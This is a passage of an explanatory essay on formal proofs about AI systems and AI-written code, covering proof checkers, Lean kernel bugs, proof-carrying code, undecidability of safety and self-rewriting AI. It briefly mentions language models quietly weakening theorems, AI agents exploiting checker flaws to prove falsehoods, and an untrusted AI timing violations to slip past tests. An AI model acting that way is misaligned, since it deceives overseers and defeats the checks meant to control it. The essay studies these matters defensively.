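# Formal proofs about AI systems and the translation of informal concepts into formal definitions

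## What a formal proof about a program establishes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, a circuit or another precisely described system has a particular property. Researchers have used it on an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and cryptographic software, mostly at great expense. Language models now write many verification proofs, which removes much of the expense. Some researchers also want to apply proof to AI systems themselves, because testing alone cannot give them the assurance they want.

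A formal proof can establish only statements expressed in its formal language. Someone must therefore first define ideas such as "harm" formally and describe the relevant part of the physical world in mathematics. How much we can learn about an AI system from a proof depends at least as much on these two translations as on the proof.

### Statements, proofs and checkers

A formal system consists of a fixed language, axioms, and inference rules. Axioms are sentences that a proof may use from the start, and inference rules allow new sentences to be derived from earlier ones. For example, a familiar rule allows B to be derived from A and "if A then B". A formal proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. The rules depend only on the form of the sentences, so a machine can check the proof without understanding its subject. Ordinary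 mathematical proofs instead persuade trained readers, who fill in the gaps themselves.

In the 1920s, the mathematician David Hilbert hoped for one formal system that would cover all of mathematics, with a mechanical procedure to decide what follows from its axioms. Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that this is impossible. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a compiler researcher, explains that it remained possible for a person or a machine to supply a proof and for a small program to check it. This program, called a proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules. Rocq (which began in 1984 as Coq), Isabelle (1986) and Lean (2013) each combine a checker with tools for writing proofs.

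To know what a proof has established, a person must read the statement and the definitions it uses, but can leave a machine to check the proof, which may be thousands of times longer. For proofs from an untrusted source, the Lean manual recommends that a trusted person write a file containing only statements, with a placeholder for each proof. The other party returns a file with the same statements and real proofs. A tool accepts the proofs only after confirming that the statements and their underlying definitions match exactly. This check is useful because language models sometimes weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove without disclosing the change, as *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns.

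When the statement is about a program, the property it attributes to the program is the specification. A specification for compression software might require that compressing any file and then decompressing it returns the original. The specification doesn't describe how the software works, and it covers every file, including odd ones no tester would think of.

Many specifications require that some bad event never happens. Computer scientists call these requirements safety properties, a much narrower use of "safety" than in ordinary speech. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives a formal definition. It treats one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation could extend to a run in P. In other words, a violation happens at an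 identifiable moment and cannot be undone. A program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties, so engineers pair them with liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens.

### A counter that never exceeds 10

For example, a program's memory might hold a single number, which starts at 0. At each step, the program adds 2 if the number is below 10 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The safety property is that the number never exceeds 10.

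The usual proof uses an invariant, which is a property that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out the bad event. Here, the property "the number is even and at most 10" works, and checking those three conditions completes the proof. The weaker property "the number is at most 10" fails because it allows 9, and from 9 the program would go to 11. The counter never reaches 9, but the check on steps has to cover every state that the property allows.

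- Start: the number begins at 0, which is even and at most 10.
- Step: suppose the number is even and at most 10. If it is below 10, then, being even, it is at most 8, so adding 2 gives an even number no greater than 10. If it is 10, it stays where it is.
- Conclusion: a number that is even and at most 10 does not exceed 10.

Together, the checks cover runs of any length, even though none of them follows the program through a run. The argument is mathematical induction on the number of steps. If some run broke the invariant, there would be a first state in which it failed. That state could not be the starting state, because the check on the start rules this out. The invariant would therefore have held in the state just before, and a single step would have broken it, which the check on steps rules out.

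A test would have done as well as a proof here, because the counter only passes through 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and then stays at 10. Either of two small changes would make it impractical to test every case. If the limit is a trillion, which is also even, the test becomes very long, while the proof stays the same word for word. If a person decides at each tick whether the counter may move, twenty ticks allow more than a million different runs, but the proof needs only one extra line, stating that a counter that stands still keeps the invariant. The proof also shows where the design is fragile. If the limit is 9 instead of 10, the check on steps fails at 8, which is where the bug occurs, because the program would jump from there to 10.

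Real software has too many possible runs to test them all. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes safety as a claim about every input and every number of steps, and each passed test as settling one instance of that claim. A single bad run refutes the claim, but a list of good runs establishes it only if the list is known to be complete. A machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so checking all of them would in principle amount to a proof, but real machines have billions of bits, which makes this infeasible. An invariant avoids the enumeration because each of its three checks concerns a single state or a single step. Finding an invariant takes ingenuity, however, and no general method succeeds for every program.

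The September 2026 release of Lean (2026) added an experimental notation in which the programmer writes the invariant beside the loop, and the software works out what must be proved and tries to prove it. In one example from the release notes, a loop adds up doubled numbers, and the invariant is that the running total stays even.

### Why length does not wear a proof down

The longer an informal argument is, the more likely it is to contain an error. If each step has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, a chain of 1,000 steps has a 37 per cent chance of being entirely right, and a chain of 10,000 steps has about one chance in 22,000. Referees can miss errors when they get tired, and authors sometimes write "clearly" where a step needs justification.

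Machine-checked proofs are often very long. The seL4 operating-system kernel had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009, and *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) puts its proof at 200,000 lines. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, takes up 5.9 gigabytes when every proof is written out in full. Lean's official checker verifies all of it in about 34 minutes of processor time on the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench for checkers.

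A formal proof's length does little to reduce its reliability because errors in checking the steps are not independent. The same program applies the same few rules to every step. If the program and the rules are sound, every step it accepts is right, whether there are ten or ten billion. If they are not, the program may accept a false theorem, and a longer proof has more chances to trigger the flaw. But the chance of accepting a false theorem cannot exceed the chance that the program or the rules contain a flaw, and people can reduce that doubt by studying one small program.

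Designers of proof assistants therefore keep the proof-checking program small. The proof that people write can be elaborate, with shortcuts and automated searches. The software expands it into a low-level proof in a simple language, which a core called the kernel then checks. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) explains that letting outsiders repeat the check is attractive because anyone who thoroughly distrusts the proof can write their own checker.

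The kernel is part of the trusted base, which is everything that a proof does not establish but that must be right for the proof to mean what people take it to mean. The axioms and rules are also part of it, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, true or false. For a safety property, the logic only has to be consistent, as Kang and Kim explain. Suppose a system proved that an unsafe program was safe. Some finite run of the program would end in a violation, and the system could prove that too by calculating the run. It would then have proved both a statement and its negation, so a consistent system never proves a false safety claim. Gödel showed that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so some trust in the axioms always remains. But every proof in the system requires this same trust, and logicians have examined the axioms for a century.

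Kernels do contain bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding one. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that both Lean and an independent checker, Nanoda, accepted it. Kumar had found a flaw in Lean's kernel and, according to the release notes for the Lean (2026) repair, a separate flaw in Nanoda that the same proof could exploit. Two months later the developers fixed three more flaws that made it possible to prove a false theorem, all of which OpenAI's internal models had found.

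These cases weaken the claim that a kernel's approval is final, but not the argument about length. Each of the routes closed in September required a deliberately constructed input, and a long proof written in good faith is unlikely to contain one by accident. A capable AI under pressure to produce accepted proofs is more likely to find one, and the remedy is to use several checkers written by different people. The Kernel Arena tests about three dozen checkers on 97 invalid proofs, all of which the official checker now rejects. Whether that will be enough is still open. *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug?* sets out a bet that within a year some incorrect Lean proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI. The Collatz file did not survive such scrutiny, since its reviewers, including Claude, spotted the cheat.

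### Three questions, one of which proof can settle

Suppose the counter belongs to an infusion pump. Each step of the program drives one stroke of the pump, each stroke is supposed to deliver 2 milligrams of a drug, and the counter keeps the total. The proof shows that the total never exceeds 10. Whether the patient is safe depends on three separate questions.

The specification gap is the difference between what people meant and what they wrote in the specification. The physician may have wanted at most 10 milligrams in any one day. The theorem limits the total since the pump was last switched on, so a nurse who restarts it at noon can give the patient 20 milligrams in a day, and the theorem still holds. It would also hold for a pump that never delivered any of the drug.

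Does the program satisfy the specification? Here the proof gives a complete answer, subject to the kernel and the axioms.

The formal model may not match the world. In the model, each stroke adds exactly 2 milligrams. If a worn valve lets 2.5 milligrams through each time, the patient has received 12.5 milligrams when the counter reaches 10, even though the proof is still correct. This is the model gap, and it covers everything the proof assumes about the hardware and its surroundings.

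*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* says that users need to trust only the specification and the proof checker. This is nearly right for a compiler, which only translates one text into another. Kang and Kim add the match between the proof's model and the deployed system, and their list is better for a pump or an AI that acts in the world. They also point out that an adversary will test this match on the real system, whereas a theorem about prime numbers has no deployed system to match.

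A further proof cannot close the specification gap, because one side of the gap is not mathematical. Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to hope for a proof that their definition of a safety property was correct, since "'good things' and 'bad things' are not well-defined concepts". They offered arguments and examples for the definition instead. Kleppmann expects that as AI makes proofs easy to produce, the main difficulty of verification will become getting the specification right.

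### What the proof may be about when the system is an AI

"A proof about an AI" can refer to three different things. Most often it is a proof about something an AI has produced. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes a general-purpose model that converted the compression library zlib from C into Lean and then proved the new code correct for every possible input. Nobody has to trust the model, because the checker accepts or rejects the proof regardless of where it came from. But the proof covers only that code, so a user learns nothing from it about the model's later work or its conduct elsewhere.

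A proof can also concern the AI's own reasoning. For example, an AI might act only after deriving, in some formal system, that the action preserves a safety property, or replace its own code only after proving the replacement safe. The object of study is then the rule the AI uses to accept conclusions, and Gödel's theorem becomes a practical obstacle because the AI is meant to rely on the soundness of the logic it reasons in.

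A proof can also be about a trained neural network, which is a program that performs a long calculation with numbers fixed by training. It can establish, for instance, that no change to a given photograph smaller than a certain amount per pixel will alter the label the network assigns. No programmer designed the calculation with an invariant in mind, so the proof has to work directly with the learned numbers, of which there may be billions. The specification is also difficult, because although it is easy to write a formula about pixels, nobody has yet written one that picks out exactly the photographs with a pedestrian in them.

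## Proofs that accompany an AI's outputs

The arrangement that lets people rely on an AI's code without trusting the AI is older than language models. In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code as a way to run programs from strangers. One use was the packet filter, a small program that a user loads into an operating system's kernel to sort incoming network traffic. Code in the kernel can reach all of the computer's memory, so a faulty or hostile filter can bring down the whole machine. The operating system could check every memory access while the filter runs, but that costs time on every packet. Necula's scheme does the checking once, before the program first runs:

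1. The host, meaning the computer that will run the program, publishes a safety policy, such as a list of the memory regions a program may read and write.
2. The author writes a program, constructs a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both.
3. The host computes a formula from the code it has received. If the formula is true, no run of the program can break the policy.
4. A small checker on the host tests whether the attached text is a proof of that formula. If it is, the host runs the program at full speed. Otherwise it refuses the program.

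Because the host computes the formula itself from the code it receives, an author cannot get a dangerous program accepted by attaching a valid proof about a harmless one. This also protects against tampering in transit. A change to the code usually changes the formula, which makes the old proof invalid. If the proof is still valid, the altered program also obeys the policy.

A proof of this kind is a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Finding a proof can take months, while checking it can take minutes. Proof-carrying code leaves finding the proof to the program's author, who knows best why the program works. By contrast, eBPF programs, which are small extensions to the Linux kernel, come without proofs, so the kernel's verifier has to determine whether they are safe. It rejects any program it cannot prove safe, and Pérez-Acle (2026) points out in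 *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that some of the rejected programs are safe.

A compiler could automatically produce the certificate for simple rules about memory. Proving richer properties took an expert, often for years, so few programs ever carried a proof.

### Language models as authors of proofs

Kleppmann argues that language models are suited to writing proofs because fabrication does little harm there. If the model produces nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Kang and Kim describe this as a loop between a statistical proposer, which offers candidate proofs, and a deductive verifier, which accepts or rejects each one. Checking always finishes, because the sizes of the candidate proof and the statement limit in advance how many steps it can take.

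Early versions of this loop needed a lot of human help. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a verification expert found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could complete many complex proof steps by itself but needed a "project manager" to guide it through a whole formalization.

In August 2026 Claude completed a far larger task with much less guidance. Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s with an argument that draws on several large areas of mathematics. Claude's proof is 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib.

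Dozens of agents worked in parallel on a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build it, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Once the tree contains the exact statement of an intermediate theorem, one agent can try to prove it while another uses it in a proof higher up the tree. The agents could also change the tree as they worked, and on the seventh day the number of proved theorems fell because a rearrangement had left some of them outside the final argument. According to Anthropic's technical report, the finished tree had 29,511 theorems, all of which the team rechecked at the end, and there were about 800 more that the final proof did not need.

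Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, said that the result proves it "with no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he also thinks that we learn nothing about mathematics from it but a great deal about formalization. That seems right, since mathematicians already knew the theorem and the outline of its proof, but they didn't know that an AI could translate an argument of this size into a form that a machine can check.

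The Fermat proof is also close to an ideal case for certification. The statement takes one line and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, so anyone who knows some Lean can read it. The project compared this statement with the one already in Mathlib and checked the proof with a second, independent kernel, so nobody has to read the proof's 13 million lines.

### Which outputs can have a proof

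An output can come with a useful proof if formal rules define exactly what it means and somebody can write down the property it should have. Mathematical proofs meet both conditions. So do programs, because the rules of the programming language or the processor determine what each instruction does.

Engineers can prove properties of a controller, a program that steers a physical device, once they have described the device in equations. The proof usually relies on an invariant, such as a range of speeds and distances that the controller keeps the device within as long as the equations hold. Plans can also be checked if a formal model lists the conditions and effects of every action. For example, a machine can step through a delivery robot's plan and confirm that each action is possible when its turn comes, that the parcel arrives, and that the robot never enters a closed corridor. In both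 cases the proof covers only the model, so the proof about the robot doesn't cover a corridor missing from its map.

Advice and open-ended text mostly fail both conditions. No formal rules define what "you should talk to your sister before you sell the house" means, and nobody has a formal definition of good advice. A machine could prove that the message has fewer than 200 words or contains no telephone number, but harmful advice can satisfy any such rule. Often part of an answer is provable. If an AI gives tax advice, a proof can show that it calculated the tax owed correctly under a formal version of the tax rules, but its advice to sell an asset this year rather than next remains a matter of judgment.

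Forecasts are a less obvious case because they look mathematical. Kang and Kim argue that no verifier can determine whether an estimated probability is the true one, because the true value depends on the world rather than on mathematical definitions. If a model gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, a checker can confirm that the number follows from the recorded data by the stated method, but not that the data and method fit tomorrow's weather.

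### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026 this division of labour was applied to ordinary software on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a collaboration with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzz-tests open-source code. A fuzz test sends random or slightly altered inputs into one entry point of a library and checks for crashes.

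The researchers turned these existing tests into specifications. A fuzz test defines which code to run, where the input goes and what counts as a failure, but it tries only some of the inputs. Claude had to prove that the same test would succeed on every input. The researchers therefore didn't have to write a new specification for each library, which would have been slow for 123 projects with different purposes.

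EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for each of 239 entry points, the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A memory-safety error is a read or write outside the memory belonging to the data in question, which attackers often exploit to take over a machine. An assertion is a condition the programmer wrote into the code, which must hold whenever the program reaches it. The number of possible inputs below the limit has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could test more than a tiny fraction of them.

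The theorem is about a modelled machine, which has a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory, and a mathematical description of how Linux responds. Each program is a single file that includes all the library code it needs, and it runs as a single thread. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs come to about 180 million lines. A Russian news report, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026), gives around 600,000 lines for the proof of a program of 18,000 processor instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The 2009 proof of the whole seL4 kernel was a third as long as the proof of that program. Yet the project took a few weeks, while earlier efforts took experts years.

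Claude also found bugs. A program that crashes on some input cannot be proved never to crash, so when a proof attempt gets stuck, the unproved case is sometimes an input that breaks the program. OpenNET reports that Claude found and repaired hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. In such cases the theorem can only be about the repaired code, so people who still run the old version have no guarantee.

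The figure of 239 includes only successes. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for entry points that Claude could not prove, along with trusted components that outsiders had not seen before, and has invited others to verify the work. It is releasing proofs only for programs that needed no changes.

A more important limit is that the property is weak. A decompression library that turned every file into an empty one would satisfy it, as long as no assertion failed. The property also doesn't cover the libraries' other entry points or faults that appear only when several threads run at once. OpenNET reports that Claude proved a much stronger property for one library, namely that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the zlib format. That proof required a specification of what the code should produce, which no fuzz test contains.

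### Machine code and the Signal protocol

The proofs of the 123 libraries are about compiled machine code, as are the proofs in two later projects. A proof about source code has to assume that the compiler is correct, because a compiler bug can turn correct source into a faulty program. Proving the machine code correct removes that assumption and works whatever language the programmer used.

The choice of processor to model matters because the RISC-V instruction set is easier to model than x86, but far more deployed machines use x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security company Zellic believes is the first published machine-checked proof that covers a 64-bit x86 Linux program from start to finish. Experts guided frontier models in building the proof, and the aim is a framework that others can reuse for other programs.

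*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. The proofs apply to libsignal's unmodified machine code for AArch64, a 64-bit Arm instruction set. The properties include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys still cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become private again after such a theft.

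In this project, one agent wrote the specifications in Lean under human guidance. A team of autonomous agents then searched for proofs, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules. People therefore have to trust only about one line for every 250 lines of proof, but 26,000 lines is still the length of several books, and an error in any of them could make a theorem mean less than it appears to.

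### When the checker is wrong

These proofs are no more reliable than the program that checked them, and AI systems have become good at finding flaws in checkers. Kang and Kim report that an OpenAI agent found two distinct ways to prove a falsehood using one of the Lean kernel flaws that the developers repaired in September 2026.

Never accepting an invalid proof is itself a safety property of the kernel, which is a program, so testing cannot establish it. Kang and Kim suggest proving the kernel correct in some further theory, in addition to using a small kernel and a second, independently written checker.

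Some false proofs do not exploit the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short "proof" of Fermat's theorem that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. Lean can evaluate an expression by following its logical definition or, much faster, by running compiled code. The two methods disagreed for one function that extracts a piece of a text. If the requested piece began at an extremely large position, the definition gave an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole original. Lean could therefore prove that the same piece was both empty and not empty, and any statement, including Fermat's theorem, follows from that contradiction.

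The developers fixed the fault within five days. Checking the proof with an independent kernel would not have exposed it, because a result from compiled code reaches the kernel as an extra axiom, and kernels accept axioms without proof. But Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list for this one included a fourth axiom in addition to the three standard ones. Anyone who receives a proof from an AI should read that list as well as the theorem's statement.

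### Why "never" has no finite witness

Even with a perfect checker, certificates have a limit that engineering cannot remove. A single bad run is a witness, or finite evidence, that a program is unsafe, but no run can be a witness that it is safe. Logicians write Σ₁ for statements that some candidate passes a check and Π₁ for statements that every candidate passes it. This explains Kang and Kim's title: safety is Π₁ because every run must be safe, and provability is Σ₁ because one valid proof is enough.

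A proof can still establish a Π₁ statement, as the counter with its invariant showed. But no method finds such a proof for every safe program, and there isn't even a kind of certificate that every safe program has. The reason goes back to Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops.

Suppose a program D could always determine whether a given program stops on a given input. Then somebody could write a program G that takes the text of any program, uses D to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, G would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction, so D cannot exist.

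Safety is also undecidable in general, by a construction that Pérez-Acle credits to a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues. For any program M, one can build a program P that runs M in an internal simulation, where M can do no damage, and performs the forbidden action once M stops. P is safe exactly if M never stops, so a procedure that sorted all programs into safe and unsafe would solve the halting problem.

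The same construction rules out a perfect system of certificates, in which every safe program has a checkable certificate and no unsafe program has one. If such a system existed, one could find out whether M stops by running M while searching through all possible certificates for P. Eventually either M would stop or a certificate would turn up, so this procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

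Pérez-Acle gives a short, readable program that poses the same difficulty as P but may look less contrived. It tests whether each even number from 4 upward is the sum of two primes. If it finds one that is not, it performs the forbidden action, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if the conjecture is true, so a certificate for the program would amount to a proof of the conjecture.

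Testing does not help here, because nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. Pérez-Acle ran the program with limits from 10 to a million steps, and it passed every time. A similar program, built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001. The test could therefore find a violation, but only if it occurred before the step limit.

### A better proposer does not change what is decidable

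Kang and Kim prove that, in one respect, even a model trained on every exploit and every proof ever written could not do better than a blind search. They consider any problem for which a machine can check a candidate answer, such as an input that might make a program misbehave or a possible proof of a theorem. A proposer suggests candidates and a verifier checks them, up to some limit on attempts. The loop then answers "yes" if a candidate passed and "no" if all of them failed.

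A "yes" is always correct because the verifier has checked the evidence, so every error is a wrong "no". Kang and Kim show that if no procedure can decide the problem in general, the loop gives a wrong "no" in infinitely many cases. If there were only finitely many wrong answers, someone could list those cases with the correct answers in a table and consult it before running the loop. The table and the loop together would then decide the problem, which contradicts the assumption.

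This argument assumes only that a computer can run the proposer and that the proposer always produces its next candidate. It applies equally to a program that lists candidates in alphabetical order and to the best model anyone will ever train. Randomness does not help either. Pérez-Acle shows that a randomized procedure that classified every program correctly with probability at least two thirds could be turned into a deterministic one that is always right.

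A better proposer is still very useful, since it finds more of the existing answers with the same resources. The Fermat proof and the 180 million lines for the open-source libraries came from this kind of improvement. But the theorem rules out treating a failed search as an answer. If a strong model looks for an exploit for a month and finds none, the program may be safe, or the exploit may be among the candidates the model hasn't tried. Likewise, if a search for a proof fails, the program may be unsafe, or its proof may be hard to find.

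The theorem also does not show how often the wrong answers occur in practice. Pérez-Acle tried to measure something close to this with 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, 30.2 per cent passed an 8-step test. Tests of 128 steps or more caught every unsafe program of up to 24 instructions. Accidental violations mostly happen early, so even a short test is good evidence for random programs. But an author who knows the length of the test can delay the violation until the test is over, which matters if the author is an AI whose intentions are in doubt.

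### What every checker leaves out

Pérez-Acle asks how far the problem extends beyond safety. In the paper, a gatekeeper reads programs from an AI and decides whether each may run. It has one rulebook for what is allowed and another for what is forbidden, and every verdict needs a certificate. Besides safety, the paper considers confidentiality, which requires a program's public output to be the same whatever the value of a secret, and response, which requires the program to eventually answer every request.

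The situation is worse for confidentiality and response than for safety. Two runs with different secrets that have published the same text so far may still diverge later. If one run stops publishing, it may have stopped for good or may only be slow, so not every leak leaves certain evidence. Similarly, a program that hasn't answered a request yet may still answer it, and one that has answered a thousand requests may not answer the next. So a complete rulebook can exist for proving programs unsafe, but not for proving them safe. No complete rulebook can exist for proving that programs meet the confidentiality or response requirement, or for proving that they violate it.

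| Requirement | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the output depend on the secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A second theorem explains the pattern. For rules about visible behaviour, evidence can confirm that a program complies only if some finite record of events settles the question and nothing the program does later can undo it. This can help people write rules that evidence can confirm. "Publishes a signed statement before it acts" can be such a rule, because one page of the log is enough to show that the program has complied. "Never acts without permission" is not, because a later action could still break it.

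For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that the rulebook can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. If a certificate existed, the program would find it and open the safe, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. No certificate can therefore exist, so the search never ends and the program is safe because it never opens the safe. The program contains the rulebook's checker and a fixed amount of extra code, so it is only slightly longer than the checker. Making the rulebook longer doesn't help, because the same construction gives a new safe program that the longer rulebook can't certify.

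If a program may run for at most *T* steps, running it in isolation for *T* steps always shows whether it opens the safe within the limit. A checker that reads the code instead, and is right about every program, must spend roughly the whole time limit on some of them. This is because somebody can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if it is "forbidden". If the checker reaches its verdict on this program well before the limit, the program has time to do the opposite, and the verdict is wrong.

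In a simulation, eight checkers were each tested on a program written to defeat them, and only the one that ran the program for the full limit was ever right. The other seven included one that ran it for half the limit, one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction and one that tossed a coin. The result also shows why the finite memory of real computers helps little, since an infallible checker for machines with *m* bits of memory needs on the order of 2*ᵐ* steps in the worst case.

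### What a checker can still guarantee

Kang and Kim explain that undecidability rules out a single procedure that sorts all programs correctly, but not a proof that a particular program is safe. These theorems therefore don't imply that nobody can prove an AI's code safe, as people sometimes conclude. Similarly, Wiles could prove Fermat's Last Theorem even though no general method decides all mathematical questions. An unsafe program has no valid proof of safety, and some safe programs have none in a given formal system, but programmers can usually avoid writing such programs.

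A gatekeeper can also work without classifying every program. Pérez-Acle distinguishes the programs it must admit, because its users need them, from all the permitted programs, which it may admit. The gatekeeper needs a checkable set that includes every program its users need and only permitted programs. If a machine can always decide membership in this set, the gatekeeper can give a verdict on every program. If a machine can only confirm membership, as with certificates, the gatekeeper admits a program when its certificate arrives and may never reach a verdict on others. Proof-carrying code works in this second way. It excludes infinitely many safe programs, but this does no harm as long as useful programs can get a proof.

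A cruder checker rejects more safe programs. The simplest safe rule is to admit only programs that contain no forbidden instruction. Pérez-Acle applied this rule to every machine of a small, fully enumerable kind. It admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five, because a larger machine is more likely to contain a forbidden instruction that it never reaches. A checker that accepts proofs can admit more of these safe programs, because a proof can show that the program never reaches the forbidden instruction.

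The Signal proofs illustrate the difference between reasoning about one program and reasoning about all programs. No rulebook for secrecy can be complete, though Pérez-Acle's definition of secrecy is simpler than the ones cryptographers use. Chaudhuri and colleagues still proved several secrecy properties of one widely used program, whose designers had worked hard to make it possible to argue that it was secure.

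Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design a system that contains an AI agent at the same time as its safety proof, instead of building the system first and looking for a proof afterwards. Often a small change is enough to make a system provably safe. Someone searching for counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture can have the program print any it finds, and leave out the instruction that opens the safe. The program does the same useful work, and the proof that it never opens the safe takes one line.

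## Proofs about an AI's own reasoning and its successors

Proof-carrying code relies on a host that doesn't change when it receives new programs. An AI that rewrites itself could also replace its proof checker. Each version would then judge whether the next one is safe, and an error in one version could pass to all its successors. In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hoped that such an AI could prove each rewrite correct before adopting it. A 1955 theorem of logic is an obstacle to this, and much of the later research consists of attempts to overcome it.

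### What the proofs were meant to show

Yudkowsky calls an AI "friendly" if its goals are good for humanity and remain so. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* quotes a 2005 mailing-list comment in which he explained the appeal of "provably correct rewrites". A formal proof doesn't become less reliable as it gets longer, but the small risks of informal judgement add up, so even a tiny chance of corrupting the AI's goals in each rewrite could become a large one over a million rewrites.

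Yudkowsky's model was chip design. A manufacturer can't patch a processor after selling it, so it makes sense to prove the design correct first. In a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he pointed out that such proofs needed both people and machines, because people overlook errors in long proofs and the search programs of the time faced too many possibilities to search through. An AI that combined a mathematician's inventiveness with a machine's reliability might keep its goals stable through many rewrites of its own code.

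According to the 2005 comment, this depended on an AI that could reason deductively at least as well as a human mathematician. Claude has since written a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so a lack of skill at proving theorems is no longer the main difficulty.

Luke Muehlhauser, who led MIRI at the time, wrote the page in 2013 to correct critics who often accused Yudkowsky of promising a "provably friendly" AI. Muehlhauser replied that the proofs would concern the AI's internal structure and wouldn't guarantee its behaviour in the physical world. He compared the phrase with "provable security" in cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could break his encryption scheme only by factoring a large number. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a chosen message. No proof checker would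 have caught this problem, because Rabin's definition of an attack didn't include such tricks. Other schemes failed because their proofs contained mistakes, which proof checkers are now good at catching.

Muehlhauser still thought proof indispensable for a self-improving AI. "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work," he wrote.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published a design for the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The machine has two parts that run in parallel. One acts in the world, using whatever method its designers gave it. The other searches for proofs in a formal system whose axioms describe the hardware, the environment, the machine's own code and a utility function that scores outcomes.

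The search looks for one kind of theorem, which states that switching to a particular new program now has a higher expected utility than carrying on with the present one. When the machine finds a proof of such a theorem, it switches. Carrying on includes searching for still better rewrites, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting. The new program may change any part of the machine, including the proof search.

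The design rejects every change that it can't prove is an improvement, and the axioms may describe the environment wrongly. A less obvious problem arises when a new program is useful mainly because of what it will prove later and then act on. To establish the new program's value, the present program must show that acting on those future proofs will turn out well, before those proofs exist.

### The Löbian obstacle

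Suppose an AI controls an infusion pump and reasons in a formal system T, which contains ordinary arithmetic and a description of the pump. An action is safe if it keeps the dose within the limit. The AI could hand over to a successor that plans better and that carries out an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. Before handing over, the AI has to prove that everything the successor does will be safe. The natural argument has three steps:

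1. The successor's code shows that if it carries out an action, T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore every action the successor carries out is safe.

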